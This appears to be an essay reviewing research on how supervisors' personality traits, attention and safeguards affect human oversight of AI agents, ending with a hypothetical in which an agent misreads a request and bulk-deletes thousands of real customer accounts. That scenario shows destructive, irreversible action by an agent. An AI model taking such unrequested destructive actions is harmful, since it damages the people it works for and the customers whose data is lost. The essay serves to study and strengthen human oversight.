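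Trust in AI is an attitude, however, and can change with experience. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the assistant may have raised their ratings. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a similar attitude measure, people's reported reliance on an AI system, explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

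The situation also affected how often people rejected wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. A person supervising an agent may have a strong reason to be right, but rarely gets such quick feedback.

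Plans are closer to what agents produce. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants also answered questions about the plan's assumptions, or about what would happen if a step changed. Need for cognition was only marginally associated with higher accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking was associated with lower accuracy (odds ratio 0.72), even though it should help people consider that a plan is wrong.

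That second result may be a mistake. In the raw data, people who examined the plan's assumptions were the most accurate group, and people were less accurate when the work contained an error. The statistical model that produced the trait results reverses both patterns. This would happen if the model had predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, open-minded people did better, and the marginal link with need for cognition also changes direction. Readers can't rely on either trait result until Ghosh and colleagues explain the reversal.

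### Accepting advice and stopping an agent

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In both cases, the person sees the advice and makes a decision about it. But an agent on auto-approve continues unless somebody stops it, so doing nothing amounts to approval. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw a web agent on video, and letting the video play counted as approving its actions.

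Stopping an agent that has gone wrong takes three steps:

chance of stopping it = chance of looking × chance of recognising the error × chance of acting

Advice experiments mostly measure whether people recognise errors. Suppose people high in need for cognition recognise 60% of errors, people low in it recognise 40%, and everyone who recognises an error acts. If both groups are always looking at the agent's work, the difference between them is 20 percentage points. If they look only a tenth of the time, they stop 6% and 4% of errors, a difference of two points. A trait that affects how often people look could matter more than one that affects how well they recognise errors, but the advice experiments cannot detect that effect.

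### Similarities with supervising a car

Supervising an agent, like driving on a motorway, can involve long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and supervisors have plenty of other things to do in that time. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment on hidden defects, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another had checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Drivers' trust in cruise control similarly grew with use.

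Rudin-Brown and Parker found that high sensation seekers paid less attention to hazards under these conditions. If the cause is a general difficulty in attending to dull tasks, the effect should also appear when people monitor a log of commands instead of a road.

The two-hour aircraft simulation provides some evidence against this. It resembles agent supervision more closely than driving does, and the extraverts in it did not neglect more images than other people. However, extraversion is only a rough stand-in for sensation seeking.

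### What changes at a desk

An agent's supervisor is in no physical danger and has nothing to steer, so reaction speed and skill at swerving or braking matter little for most failures. A driver can see that a car is leaving its lane, but a supervisor may have to read code or compare a result with the original request to notice a failure. That favours people who know the subject. Subject knowledge also helped in the hidden-defect experiment, while gender made no detectable difference.

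Some people supervise several agents at once. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Sensation seekers might do better than other people when supervising several agents and worse when supervising one, as with remote vehicles.

Pausing an agent also does little harm in many cases, whereas a driver who brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash. Suppose that stopping to look takes two minutes and a missed mistake takes five hours to repair. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2 ÷ 300, or about 0.7%. Cautious and bold supervisors should both stop at the first sign of trouble, unless the task is dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a live database.

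Even when pausing an agent is easy, the result depends on how the agent handles the pause. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched ten professional designers use an agent that worked on the same canvas as they did. The designers sometimes wanted to step in, but were put off because the agent sometimes misread or reversed their edits. In a second study, twelve designers used an agent that tracked what they were doing, and they worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 turns. The two studies differed in other ways, so they do not show how much the redesign helped. Still, a supervisor who is reluctant to intervene may have learned from experience that intervening makes things worse.

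### Being able and willing to intervene

Two papers from 2026 apply human-factors research to the oversight of AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for overseeing AI in high-risk work. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act effectively. The human factors they list include motivation, alongside knowledge and skills. They warn that people without real control can end up responsible for preventing harm but powerless to do so.

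The framework also distinguishes between taking over from a failed system, which requires knowing what is going on, and detecting an error and deciding whether to override it. Someone could be good at one but not the other. Gaube and colleagues developed these ideas at a research seminar and illustrate them with examples, including an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. They did not run a new experiment, so the framework can guide what researchers measure, but it isn't evidence that motivated overseers do better.

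*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's supervisor has to follow its plan, remember what it has done and judge each request, which puts a heavy load on working memory. As the requests keep coming, people stop reading them. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it. The paper recommends deliberate interruptions at important moments, training to recognise fatigue, rotating supervisors and keeping their skills in use.

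On this account, supervisors may start out willing to intervene but lose the habit because they seldom need to. The change happens within each person over time, so a trait score from their first week might be a poor predictor of how they supervise a year later.

The evidence is a review of earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation or on chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues rely several times on an interview study of 17 developers that Passi co-wrote, which recorded what people did but did not follow them over time. In the hidden-defect experiment, people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than others. That is weak evidence against the claim, because the experiment included only 36 people and the frequent users may have been better supervisors to begin with. Testing the claim would require measuring the same people's ability to catch planted errors before and after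 months of using agents.

### Which effects of sensation seeking might survive?

Sensation seeking might matter in a car in three ways, and the effect of boredom has the clearest counterpart in supervising agents. But an agent's supervisor is often free to leave, whereas a driver who looks away is breaking the rules. If patient people also open another window as soon as the agent starts, the gap between them and sensation seekers in who looks away will be smaller than on a motorway. The two groups might differ instead in how long they stay away, or in whether they set up an alert before they go.

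The startle findings are the least likely to carry over. In the laboratory, high and low sensation seekers differed when they expected a loud noise or saw a threatening picture, and an agent's error involves neither. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between tasks with a visible failure and tasks without one. The team compared whole tasks lasting several minutes, so it could have missed a brief startle, but that would hardly matter to someone who has minutes to respond. An interest in novelty could still help a supervisor who notices an odd line in the log and decides to investigate, but this is untested.

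Risk tolerance probably also matters for people who supervise AI agents, but it would affect earlier decisions. In a car, it might affect whether a driver swerves into a small gap after a failure. A supervisor makes the risky decisions before the failure, when choosing what the agent can access and whether it needs permission to act. Those decisions are more like choosing a driving speed, which also happens before anything goes wrong, and sensation seekers tend to choose higher speeds.

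Developers who give agents more autonomy do not seem to compensate with closer review or more safeguards. In Wu and colleagues' survey, higher autonomy was associated with more frequent approval of actions without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. It was not reliably linked to the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. The survey does not show whether sensation seekers grant more autonomy, but if they do, they may be taking a real risk.

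### Boredom or thrills?

Among the components of sensation seeking, boredom susceptibility is more likely than thrill seeking to matter for people who supervise AI agents. A dislike of routine applies directly to watching an agent repeat similar commands. Reading log files offers little thrill, and someone who would like to try skydiving may still be careful with a customer database.

Zuckerman's scale is a poor way to test this because its boredom scores are noisy and some items are about predictable people rather than dull tasks. A questionnaire on boredom proneness or everyday attitudes to risk might predict more.

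Disinhibition could matter if it makes people ignore a company's rule about reviewing commands, although questions about wild parties measure that only indirectly. Experience seekers may try new agents before other people do, which would expose them to more failures without making them worse at handling each one.

The findings on some other traits are at least as likely to carry over. Impulsive people might approve an agent's request before reading it, just as they switched off the automation early in the fog. People with an external locus of control might wait for an agent to recover without their help, as drivers with this trait seemed to do when cruise control failed. Waiting does much more harm if the agent is deleting files than if it is stuck in a loop.

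Conscientiousness might help most with preparation, such as making backups and testing the result. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were not checking enough and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Anxious people might worry more about agents, but worry does not necessarily lead to precautions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers' concern about risks was not reliably linked to their use of safeguards in any of 80 comparisons.

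Knowing about incidents did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the link remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a correlation between answers on one questionnaire, so it does not show that learning about incidents makes anyone careless.

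### An unwanted bulk deletion

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to delete old test accounts from a company's database, then turns to another task. The agent misreads the request and starts deleting all old accounts, including those of 12,000 real customers. It deletes 20 real accounts a second, so it will finish in ten minutes.

A supervisor who looks back after two minutes and stops the agent at once loses 2,400 accounts, while one who does so after eight minutes loses 9,600. If the second supervisor stayed away longer because of boredom, the extra 7,200 lost accounts are due to personality. The table shows how this difference depends on the set-up.

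| Set-up | Real accounts lost if the supervisor looks back after 2 minutes | After 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, 20 deletions a second | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| No safeguards, one command deletes everything in a second | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| An alert after 100 deletions, and the supervisor stops the agent 30 seconds later | 700 | 700 |
| The agent has no permission to delete real accounts | 0 | 0 |
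| The database keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, and the supervisor restores them | 0 | 0 |

Personality can change the outcome in the first row because the damage builds slowly enough for someone to interrupt it. In the second row, the damage is complete before either supervisor could read the command. The alert removes the difference between the supervisors only if both respond to it equally fast. A supervisor who has had 50 false alarms that week might ignore it, whatever their personality.

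An agent that needed approval would wait until the supervisor returned, but the supervisor would still have to read the request. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and an impulsive person might be even more likely to do so. A prompt that said "delete 12,400 accounts" would probably help more than one that showed a line of database code, because a supervisor who expected 400 would notice the number.

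After looking back, the supervisor still has to recognise the problem. They would expect the count of deletions to rise rapidly during a clean-up, so they have to consider whether it is too high. If that takes another minute, the agent deletes 1,200 more accounts. Knowing roughly how many test accounts there should be would save most of that minute, and someone who enjoys effortful thinking but doesn't know the number might take longer.

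Backups limit the damage no matter who is supervising, but they have to be recent and stored where the agent can't delete them. If the last backup is from 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 3 p.m., restoring it could lose 13 hours of changes.

The supervisor's personality might affect whether these safeguards exist. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% restricted what their agents could access. A freelancer working alone may make those choices. In a company, an administrator may have made them for everyone, in which case careless and careful supervisors would start with the same protection.
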